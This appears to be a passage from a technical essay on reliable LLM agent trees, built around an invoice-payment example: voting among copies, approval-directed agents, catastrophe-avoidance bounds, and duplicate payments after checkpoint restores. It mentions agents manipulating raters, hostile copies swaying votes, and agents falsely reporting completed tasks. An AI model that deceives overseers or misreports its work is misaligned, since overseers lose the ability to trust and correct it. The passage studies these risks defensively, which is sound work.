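*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives a recent formal version. It defines an agent as a function of a slice of the shared state and a stream that supplies the model's responses and any human decisions. The same slice and stream always produce the same output. Tools are pure functions of the slice, and no agent can see another's slice or receive its proposal. One agent therefore can't influence another through a note left in a shared folder.

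The rule would have little downside in the invoice task. The payment subagent would return an amount, an account and an invoice number, and the email subagent would return a draft. The orchestrator could ask each subagent for several versions and compare them before any payment or email went out.

Information is harder to handle when someone can get it only by acting. The company may have to phone the supplier or send a one-cent transfer to confirm the supplier's new bank details. Under the rule, a node that requires this fact has to include that requirement in its answer. The root's output is then a proposal to make the phone call, and the tree runs again with the result.

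The nodes stay pure, but every such fact requires a trip through the root. An agent that edits code, runs the tests and edits again could need hundreds of trips. The root can group requests that don't depend on one another, but that doesn't help when each result determines the next question. The phone call isn't re-runnable either, because a supplier who hears the same question three times may answer differently the third time or start to worry about the customer.

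Resource pointers also limit parallel work. Only one worker can hold an uncopyable pointer, so ten subagents can't each negotiate with the supplier. This is a serious limit because amplification gets its strength from several copies working on the same problem. Separate pointers for the bank and the inbox would let two jobs run at once, but only if the resources are separate, unlike two payment tools that draw on the same account.

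Proposals avoid part of this problem. Ten subagents can each draft an opening offer, and the orchestrator can choose one or let them vote. But no design would let them try all ten offers to find out which works best, because there is only one supplier and it remembers earlier offers.

Finally, the root's own action may be irreversible. Suppose each of 20 actions has an independent 1% chance of being a mistake that nobody can repair. The chance of at least one such mistake is

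1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The rule does not repair these mistakes, but it lets the company do as much checking as it will pay for before each action. Some current runtimes hold effects back until someone approves them. But checking works only if the record contains some sign of the problem. If a forged invoice is convincing and nothing in the record contradicts it, a thousand pure nodes may all recommend paying it.

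### Judging proposals before execution

In 2014, before describing HCH, Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which depends on this check. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can rate actions the agent never takes, so each rating is an answer to a question, and a tree of pure nodes can supply it. Christiano wanted the overseer to be more capable than the process that generates the actions, and saw amplification as a way to achieve that.

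The timing of the judgment also affects the agent's incentives. *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) takes up Abram Demski's argument that an agent trying to earn a good rating after it acts can succeed by deceiving or manipulating the rater. If the rater judges the plan beforehand, a plan to manipulate them will generally score badly.

The overseer must also choose the ratings carefully, as Christiano showed with a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Similarly, suppose the agent handling the invoice thinks there is a 1% chance that the bank details are forged, and believes that the overseer would know. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, paying now has an expected rating of 0.99 and phoning the supplier first has 0.01, so the agent pays.

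But an unnecessary phone call does very little harm. If the overseer rates the call 0.995 when the details are genuine and 1 when they are forged, its expected rating is about 0.995, and the agent phones first. The overseer has to rate the harmless alternatives almost as highly as the best action, or the agent will ignore small chances of an irreversible loss.

Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification can produce such agents and identifies two problems for approval in general. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and human judges could not rate that many for an AI. A learned model would have to rate them instead, and its ratings may differ from the judge's. The judge's knowledge also limits the agent, because nobody can sensibly rate a plan they don't understand. Judging only the root's proposals leaves fewer plans to rate, four in the invoice task, but doesn't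 help a judge who lacks the knowledge to assess one.

Human judges can miss obvious dangers. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Most single requests are probably harmless, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they give some reason to show the judge a whole plan before asking about each step.

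## Error correction by asking several copies

A tree of reliable nodes can still be unreliable as a whole, because errors accumulate within it as they do over a series of actions. If an answer depends on ten decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of spoiling the result, it will be bad about 9.6% of the time.

Iterated amplification can compound the problem, because each round of training builds on the last. If distillation passes the 9.6% failure rate on to the new model and the next tree relies on ten decisions by that model, the rate rises to 63%, and to above 99.99% after one more round.

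Engineers protect computers against faulty parts by computing a result three times and taking the majority. In 2016 Christiano proposed a similar method for amplification, called reliability amplification. In its simplest model, each copy is hostile with probability ε and otherwise sound, whatever the question. The aim is to combine several copies into a group whose probability of failure is much lower than ε.

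### Three copies deliberate and vote

For a single decision, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample three copies and let them discuss the question.
2. Have each copy propose an action.
3. Let each copy approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Take the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Three sound copies will produce a sound action. Two or three hostile copies will probably produce a bad one, but that many turn up only with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³. The interesting case is a single hostile copy, which has probability 3ε(1 − ε)². Write r for the chance that its proposal wins. The group then fails with probability

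3ε(1 − ε)²r + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

When ε is 1% and the sound copies can't tell good proposals from bad, the choice is random, so r is 1/3 and the group fails 1.01% of the time. The extra copies don't help. If the sound copies let a bad proposal through one time in ten, the failure rate falls to 0.32%. If they always recognize a bad proposal, it falls to 0.03%. In this best case, the group's failure rate is roughly proportional to ε², so halving each copy's error rate cuts the group's to about a quarter.

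That is enough to offset the growth of errors in the tree. If each of ten decisions has a 0.03% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3%, which is less than the 1% for one decision by one copy. Each further round of amplification then lowers the error rate. With ten decisions per tree, this works only if each copy's error rate starts below about 3.5%. If it starts at 5%, at least one of the ten voted decisions is wrong 7% of the time, and the errors grow from round to round.

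Christiano expected real groups to fall short of the best case and cut errors by only some constant factor. The vote would then have to reduce errors by more than the tree multiplies them. Deliberation also takes time that each copy could have spent on the question, so the group becomes more reliable but loses some ability.

### What the vote depends on

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. Suppose instead that 0.1% of invoices mislead every copy, perhaps because the supplier writes twelve hundred dollars as "1.200" and the copies read it as $1.20. The copies' other errors, about 0.9%, remain independent. Three copies then fail about 0.12% of the time, four times the earlier figure, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1%.

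Language models often do fail together. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)c),

where c is the average correlation between two attempts' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes.

Using different models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Better models may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes become more similar as capabilities rise.

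Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning on, up from 38% with it off. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

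Error correction by voting also requires the copies to have similar abilities. Two sound copies can outvote a hostile one of equal skill, but a much more capable hostile copy could talk them into a bad action or propose one whose flaws they can't see. Christiano gives the extreme case of two humans grouped with a malicious superintelligence, where the humans' majority would offer little protection.

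The copies must also be able to agree on one good answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies can't recognize good answers other than their own, the bad answer is as likely to win a vote as any other, so voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a web agent propose several next actions at each step and carry out the most popular one. On one set of tasks, ten proposals per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%. On another, with longer tasks on real websites, twenty proposals lowered it from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because votes for similar actions counted separately when their wording differed. With five proposals per step, letting the model compare the options and choose one raised success on the longer tasks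 from 20.2% to 27.4%.

Copies can judge a proposal without each having to come up with the same one. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had one model write a response and six copies vote on whether to accept it. If fewer than four approved, the model wrote another. In one test, a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the unchecked model ended up with a wrong answer 62% of the time. With voting, 15.6% of accepted responses were wrong, and the process cost 6.6 times as much. The method can work even when there are thousands of acceptable answers, provided that the checkers don't approve some bad answer more often than every good one.

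### Proposing and acting

All these procedures compare proposals before any copy acts. If every copy acts instead, adding copies increases the risk. The table gives the chance of at least one bad action, assuming each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing. The voting column also assumes that a sound majority always wins.

| Copies | Copies propose and vote, then one action follows | Every copy acts |
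|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.97% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.90% |

Letting three copies each act is about 100 times as likely to produce a bad action as having them vote, and about three times as likely as using one copy. Even in the 97.03% of cases where all three copies are correct, they pay the invoice three times, and the supplier receives $3,600.

If the bank's payment tool is idempotent, it could treat the three correct payments as one, but a payment to the wrong account would still go through. Voting after the copies have acted may identify the mistaken payment, but only once the money has gone.

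Trying every action and keeping the best outcome requires a way to return to the start. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) tests this approach for robots by running each candidate action from the same initial state. Since a real robot generally can't reset the world, the paper uses the method only as an upper bound on what better selection could achieve.

Some software agents are already more cautious when making changes than when exploring. The agent in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) generates 16 candidate actions at each step and executes one. While it explores a code repository, it favours actions unlike those it has already taken. Once several candidates would write something, it looks for broad agreement among them.

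### When one decision leads to the next

In the original proposal, Christiano noted that voting on each action separately creates a problem, because a capable agent may first form a plan and then take an action that makes sense only as part of it.

Suppose a supplier has delivered only some of the goods on a $1,200 invoice. One copy plans to pay in full and claim a credit on the next order, another plans to withhold payment until the rest arrives, and a third plans to pay only for what came. Each plan is reasonable, but if the group adopts the first copy's action, the other two may not know how to continue its plan or notice when it goes wrong. The group then depends on the first copy, because the others can't easily take over if it fails later.

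Christiano's remedy is for the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on. A plan shared by any two copies would also be enough, as long as the third could judge between them if they later disagreed.

Irreversible actions add a problem that a shared plan doesn't solve. While the copies have only made proposals, they can go back to the first vote and choose differently. Once the company has paid in full, it can no longer withhold the money, however well every copy understands that alternative, and later votes can only choose among the options that remain. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general, counting everything that an early wrong action rules out as part of the harm it does.

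The copies need to compare whole plans before the first irreversible step. They should also examine any irreversible step closely even when they agree, because they may all have made the same mistake.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work on a very large scale when the steps are pure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

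The MAKER system used separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current arrangement of disks. It returned the next move and the resulting arrangement, both of which were passed to the following step.

For each step, the system kept sampling answers until one led every other by d votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

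1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

Suppose p is 99.9%. Taking the first answer at every step gives practically no chance of finishing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a chance of about 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly more answers per step.

Meyerson and colleagues required the winning answer to lead by three votes. They also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model had become confused. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter answers. Discarding the misformatted and overlong answers also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

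The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Errors were close to independent. In two earlier trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times. Step 10,241 still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues printed for that step, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and taken disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2.

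The system could resample freely because the puzzle existed only as text. The calls had no tools and moved no physical disks, and each step began from only the winning answer of the previous one. With at least three samples per step, the system took more than 3.1 million samples in total. At an error rate of one in a thousand, about 3,100 of them would have been wrong. The system could discard those, but if each sample had made a payment, about 3,100 wrong payments would already have been made.

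The puzzle also suited voting because the strategy allowed exactly one correct move at each step, so the system could count identical answers without judging whether two different ones were equally good. The experiment tested whether a model could carry out a given plan. It did not test how well the method works when the model has to devise one.

### Correcting a model by retraining it

Developers can still use errors that get past a vote as training data. If a model mishandles an invoice, for example, they can train it on the correct response. This method allows some mistakes, so it works well only when a few mistakes cannot do much harm.

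Christiano calls such situations low-stakes and sets a target for them. Over a long series of decisions, the system's total utility should fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

O(ρk√T).

Here an aligned model is one that acts as its overseers would want. The symbols mean:

- T is the number of decisions.
- k is the delay before training takes effect: the developers can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k.
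- ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to expected utility, assuming that the system acts well from then on.
- O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of".

The square root reflects learning. With 100 times as many decisions, the permitted loss grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks.

Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 decisions about invoices, with a delay of 10 decisions. If the worst mistake is misfiling an invoice, which costs $5 to fix, then ρk√T is 5 × 10 × 100 = $5,000, or 50 cents per decision. If the agent also has a payment tool that could irretrievably send $50,000 to a fraudster, ρk√T rises to $50 million. This is a limit, not a forecast, but it is too high to give the company any useful assurance. Because ρ is a maximum, a single opportunity for such a payment among the 10,000 decisions is enough to raise it.

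The assumption of good behaviour afterwards explains why reversibility matters so much. If the company could always recover a mistaken payment for a $30 fee, an agent that acted well from then on would recover it, and the mistake would contribute only about $30 to ρ. If nobody can recover the money, good behaviour afterwards doesn't reduce the loss.

The argument for the target has gaps. Standard training methods provably meet such a bound when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano expects, on heuristic grounds, that something similar holds for them. The argument also holds only if the system can't corrupt its own training or seize resources before the developers can retrain it. Many low-stakes decisions can also add up to great harm if each is a small step that people don't understand.

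### Learning to avoid catastrophes

Christiano had earlier described a different problem for high-stakes settings, called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. During training, the developers can ask a judge whether a given record of observations and actions is catastrophic, even if the situation it describes never occurred. There is no time to ask the judge once the agent is acting in the world.

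With unlimited computing power, developers could search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, train the agent against that behaviour, and repeat until they found no more. Such a search is far too large in practice. Christiano instead proposes adversarial training, in which a second model invents situations meant to make the agent fail. With either method, the agent makes its catastrophic mistakes only in imagined situations, which developers can re-run at will.

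The approach assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the judge looked only at outcomes, no policy could meet that standard, because an environment could produce a disaster regardless of what the agent did. The judge therefore has to assess whether the agent's decision was catastrophically bad given what it had observed.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that learns while it acts. In each round the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in every round. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus its own.

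The total extra risk of catastrophe has to approach zero. This is stricter than the standard for low-stakes decisions, where the average loss has to shrink but the total may keep growing. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor. It can apply the mentor's advice to similar inputs under the model's assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

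They prove that asking in a shrinking share of rounds isn't enough in general. The agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Advice about one section gives no information about the others, and the agent asks too seldom to cover them all. It has to guess in the rest, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up until catastrophe is nearly certain.

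The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that mostly follows a standard learning method, which it updates by asking the mentor at random intervals. It also asks whenever the current input is too different from every earlier input where the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. An agent paying invoices this way would handle familiar suppliers itself and ask a manager about new bank details. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

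Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question then approach zero, but the speed depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret over T rounds is T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds, the bounds are 1% and 100,000 questions with one feature, and about 52% and 720,000 questions with ten. These are upper limits, so an agent may do much better, but they guarantee little for an input as complicated as a real invoice and its correspondence.

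The agent in this model also can't change which actions will be safe later, except by causing a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody can reset the world. Its agent can come close to the mentor's average performance while asking less and less often.

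In both papers, the agent asks a mentor instead of learning by trial and error. A tree of pure nodes could in principle be the mentor, since the agent can consult it before acting. But the guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor, so the tree would have to be almost always safe. If every copy in the tree misreads "1.200" as $1.20, the agent will learn to misread it too.

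## Retrying after a failure

Even a carefully checked action can fail partway. A payment subagent may send a transfer to the bank and then crash, lose its connection or get a reply it can't read. Someone then has to restart the invoice task, and doing so from the beginning would repeat both the work and its effects. Many agent frameworks (the software that runs a model and its tools) therefore save copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints, and can restore one after a failure. Developers also call restoring a checkpoint a rollback or a rewind.

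### What a checkpoint saves

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, sorted 12 agent systems by how much their checkpoints cover:

| What the checkpoint covers | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's own records, such as messages, intermediate results and pending steps | LangGraph, CrewAI, Google ADK | Project files, running programs, outside services |
| Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Cline, Hermes, Claude Code | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
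| A whole sandbox, with its files, memory and running programs | E2B | Outside services |

Checkpoints do not cover outside systems such as a bank or a supplier's inbox. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes how a rewind works in the company's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The developer picks an earlier request to undo. ADK then returns the session's data and files to their state before that request and hides the undone requests from the model. Google leaves it to the developer to reverse any changes a tool has made to outside systems.

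Restoring the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment therefore leaves it with no record of having paid, even though the supplier already has the money. This mismatch can't occur in an uninterrupted run. The opposite mismatch can also follow a restore. In Anthropic's developer guide *File checkpointing*, rewinding the files leaves the conversation intact, so the agent may remember edits that no longer exist.

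Claude Code's checkpoints track changes made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. They also miss most edits by subagents, and Anthropic advises users to revert those with Git, a version control program. A user who rewinds the main agent by an hour can therefore find its subagents' work from that hour still in place.

In LangGraph, a developer can group several steps into a subgraph, which the parent graph treats as a single step by default. If the parent goes back to a point before the subgraph, the whole subgraph runs again. LangChain's *Use time travel* calls this replay, but it is re-execution, because the model calls and requests to outside services all happen again. If one subgraph pays a supplier and then sends an email, retrying after the email fails can pay the supplier a second time.

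### Why ordinary software can retry

Lost replies are an old problem in programming, and payment companies offer a standard remedy. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes its version. The client attaches a unique key, such as a long random string, to its request. Stripe saves the result of the first request with that key and returns it whenever the key is sent again. A client that loses its connection can therefore resend the request with the same key without paying twice.

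If the saved result is an error, repeating the key returns the same error. If the client changes the amount but keeps the key, Stripe refuses the request. Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and a request that reuses a removed key counts as new.

The client has to store the key it used somewhere that survives a crash. Some systems handle this through durable execution, which lets a program continue as if it had never crashed. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly (2025) explains that durable execution separates a program's control flow, which determines what to do next, from its side effects. According to LangChain's *Durable Execution*, developers should wrap each side effect in a task whose result the software saves. When the program resumes, it reads the saved results of finished tasks instead of rerunning those tasks.

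A step that was under way during the crash has no saved result. By default, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, runs the step again, so its code must be safe to repeat. For card charges and one-off text messages, AWS recommends a setting that attempts the step at most once. This prevents a second charge, but the first one may never have gone through.

Idempotency keys and saved results work only if a restarted program makes the same request as before. It will if its developers take ordinary care, because it still has the same instructions and saved data.

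### A restored agent writes a new request

The assumption fails for a restored language model because it writes its next request from scratch. Zheng and colleagues point out that small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even at a sampling temperature of zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token.

In one example, an agent transfers $500 under a random reference number it has created. The agent then crashes, and the framework restores it to the moment before the transfer. It repeats the transfer with a new reference number. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number, so it sends another $500. The bank's protection against duplicates has worked as designed, and both payments look legitimate in its records.

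Zheng and colleagues tested this on simulated outside services, using Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. All 10 restored runs produced a duplicate, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restore. The experiment was small, and they placed the checkpoint directly before the irreversible action, where a restore does the most damage. The results show that restoring causes duplicates, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

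They also collected problem reports from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks, and found repeated tool calls or other trouble with side effects in every one. The reports include duplicate emails, repeated charges and an undo that reverted unrelated agents' work. Some problems did not begin with a checkpoint. In Claude Code, for example, users reported that a tool ran again after they had approved it. None of the 12 frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

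The proposed remedy, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps and reference numbers, and compares those that show the agent's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. If the purpose matches a logged call, ACRFence returns the recorded result. Any other call requires an explicit fork. ACRFence also warns an agent that is about to reuse an approval it has already used up.

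Zheng and colleagues have not implemented or evaluated this defence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call. Suppose the company owes the same supplier for two invoices of $1,200 each. A model that compares only amounts and recipients would treat the second payment as a repeat and return the result of the first, leaving the second invoice unpaid. Comparing invoice numbers as well prevents this mistake, but only if someone knows to include them.

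Another option is to record the model's decisions as well as the tools' results. Restate, an add-on for ADK that Google documents, writes every model call and tool execution to a journal, so a crashed agent resumes from the last recorded step. If the journal already contains the model's request to pay, the software can resend that request without asking the model for a new one. This helps after a crash, but not when someone deliberately rewinds to a point before the model made the decision.

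### Agents that remember the failed call

An agent that still remembers its first attempt can at least check whether it worked. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well such agents do. The benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injects 12 kinds of behaviour, such as timeouts and partly completed batches. A hidden ledger records what really happened. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes.

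When a payment had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always checked for the payment before retrying. They produced a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. But when the first request was still on its way, the agents checked, found no payment and sent a second request, and then both arrived. The strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of these episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%.

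Li proves that more careful checking can't solve the problem of late requests. The proof compares two worlds in which a payment request times out. The request is lost in the first world and takes effect after a delay δ in the second. Until then, every lookup gives the same result in both worlds. An agent that always finishes the job in the first world must resend the payment within some time T. If δ is longer than T plus any lag in the lookup, the agent will also resend it in the second world, and the supplier will be paid twice.

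The proof doesn't apply if the agent knows the longest possible delay, since it can wait that long and then check. But few services publish this limit, and none of LIMBO's tools did. Keys avoid the problem because the late request and the repeat carry the same key. When Li let every tool that changes something accept a key, agents used keys in 98% of episodes and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of episodes ended with every action done exactly once.

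The agents seldom noticed their mistakes. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In a tree, a parent may see only a subagent's summary, so the orchestrator would read "supplier paid" and go on to the email.

Software that attaches the key needs a rule for making it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a wrapper around an agent's tools. The wrapper first checks whether the intended effect is present, absent or unknown, and retries only if it is absent. The retry uses a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. The wrapper significantly reduced duplicates in 300 simulated runs with one model.

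That formula works when the same agent soon repeats the same request. In the invoice task, the key would change if the orchestrator gave the payment to a new subagent, if the model reworded the payment note, or if the retry fell in a later time window. A key based on the purpose of the action, such as "payment of invoice 4471", would stay the same in all three cases.

### Where rollback helps

Rollback can make agents considerably better at tasks where the world goes back along with the agent. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, developed a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection. Before each action, the software stores the environment's state, s, and the agent's history, h. It also keeps a memory, M, outside the checkpoints. Rolling back from step t to an earlier step r changes all three:

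(sₜ, hₜ, M) → (sᵣ, hᵣ, M⁺).

The environment and the history return to the past, while the memory gains what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt.

A reviewer, which is another call to the same model, decides when to roll back. It checks the run whenever the agent asks for help, and at intervals that shorten when the run seems to be going badly. A selector finds the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure, then picks the latest checkpoint that would avoid it, so the agent keeps as much good work as possible. The memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reasons the last attempt failed.

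Yu and colleagues tested the method on household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and research questions that require web searches and files (GAIA). With each of three models, it had the highest average success rate, 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the next best method. It came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it reached 50.7% and a method that restarts the whole task with written notes on the failure reached 52.6%.

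They also separated the two parts of the method on the 271 ScienceWorld tasks. The table gives the success rates:

| Model | No recovery | Memory only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

For the two stronger models, the combination clearly beats either part alone. For the smallest model, it beats rollback alone by about three tasks, which could easily be chance. Rolling back at the wrong points can also lower performance. An older method, GA-Rollback, averaged 47.7% across the three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3, well below the 62.9% of an agent with no recovery. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the new method.

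These gains depend on environments that the software can restore. When either text world had no saved snapshot, the researchers reset it and repeated the actions they wanted to keep. For GAIA, they restored the agent's local files. Yu and colleagues note that a checkpoint can't retract an email already sent. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent and its environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. According to Li, it treats calls to outside services as irreversible. After a rewind, it takes the results of those calls from its log.

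The memory in Yu and colleagues' method describes earlier progress as past achievements that no longer hold, because the rollback has undone them. In a text world, for example, a key picked up during an abandoned attempt is back where it was. This rule would be dangerous in the invoice task, because a supplier paid during an abandoned attempt still has the money. An agent that filed the payment under past attempts could conclude that it needed to pay again. The memory therefore needs to store lessons about what went wrong separately from records of outside effects, and the agent must treat those effects as facts about the present.

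### A record of effects

Software can't make such a record reliable just by choosing when to save it. Wu and colleagues tested both possible orders on 96 small workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. Software that acts first can lose the record and repeat the action, while software that saves first can record an action that never happened and then skip it. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 cases when the software acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Wu and colleagues recommend transactions, idempotency guarantees or lasting records of effects, which can tie the agent's progress to what happened outside it.

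A record and a key together can close the gap if the software writes to the record twice. Before the payment, it saves the exact request and its key. Afterwards, it adds the result. If the machine crashes in between, the record might contain this entry:

```
purpose    pay supplier for invoice 4471
request    $1,200 to account ending 0932
key        invoice-4471-payment
approval   finance manager, 10:02, used
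status     sent 10:03, result unknown
```

The software then sends the saved request again with the same key. If the first request never arrived, the bank pays now; otherwise, it returns the original result. Li proves that repeating a request this way until a confirmation arrives produces exactly one effect, provided the service acts on each key only once. The model takes no part in the retry, so it cannot generate a new reference number.

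If the entry has been unresolved for longer than the bank keeps its keys, sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, so a person should check the account first. If the bank has saved an error, it will keep returning that error for the same key, and someone has to confirm that no money moved before authorizing a new attempt with a new key. If a service doesn't accept keys, the company can only check whether the action went through, wait, or ask a person, and sometimes it will have to leave the result uncertain.

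The entry names a specific invoice, amount and account because an agent restored from a checkpoint that says to pay "the current balance" may pay a different sum from the one the manager approved. In the saved states of agents across five frameworks, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the saved state. The word "now" appeared 222 times and "current state" 178 times. They recommend saving the actual time, object and version instead.

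They also found that restored agents were more likely to take a different path when the checkpoint left out the order of the steps, the conditions for success or relevant facts about the environment. For the invoice task, the checkpoint should specify that payment comes before the email and that success means exactly one payment of $1,200. The agent then has fewer decisions to make again, though its new request may still differ from the original.

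In a tree, the record has to belong to the whole task. A new subagent has no information about what its crashed predecessor did, and rewinding a parent can run all its children again. The software that carries out payments should therefore check the record on every request, whichever node makes it. The record also has to stay outside every checkpoint, or a rewind would erase the entry most needed to prevent a repeat payment.

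The orchestrator needs the record to decide what to do next, but a subagent that re-reads the invoice should not see the record, because the amount already paid could sway its reading. Suppose the second reading shows that the correct amount was $1,020. The record prevents another payment but does not undo the first, so the orchestrator's next step is to ask the supplier to refund $180.

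## Checking a node by asking what would have happened

A company that has overpaid a supplier by $180 will want to know which subagent caused the mistake and how many other invoices went wrong in the same way. The answers depend on what the orchestrator would have paid with a correct reading, and what objections a manager would have raised to payments that no manager saw. Four checks can help, and they require very different things of a node.

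| Check | How it works | What it can show | Does anything act again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | Ask another copy the same question | Whether the copies agree | Only if the node itself acts |
| Substitution | Change one subanswer and re-run the nodes above it | Whether that subanswer changed the outcome | Yes, if any of those nodes acts |
| Random audit | Have a person judge a random sample of recorded decisions | How often decisions are bad | No |
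| Predicted verdict | Before acting, predict what a person would say | Whether this action should go ahead | No |

Voting relies on fresh copies. If a second subagent reads the invoice as $1,020, the disagreement shows the orchestrator that at least one reading is wrong. It doesn't show whether the wrong reading led to the overpayment, since the amount might have come from the supplier's email instead.

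### Changing one answer

To find out, a developer can replace the subanswer "$1,200" with "$1,020", keep the other subanswers the same and run the orchestrator again. If it now proposes to pay $1,020, the reading affected the proposed payment. In a tree of pure nodes, only the changed node's ancestors and any new subquestions they generate have to run.

A developer who doesn't know the right answer can have the model make the same decision again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) holds every earlier step fixed, draws a new decision from the same model at the chosen step and lets the agent carry on. Repeating this many times shows how often the run still ends badly.

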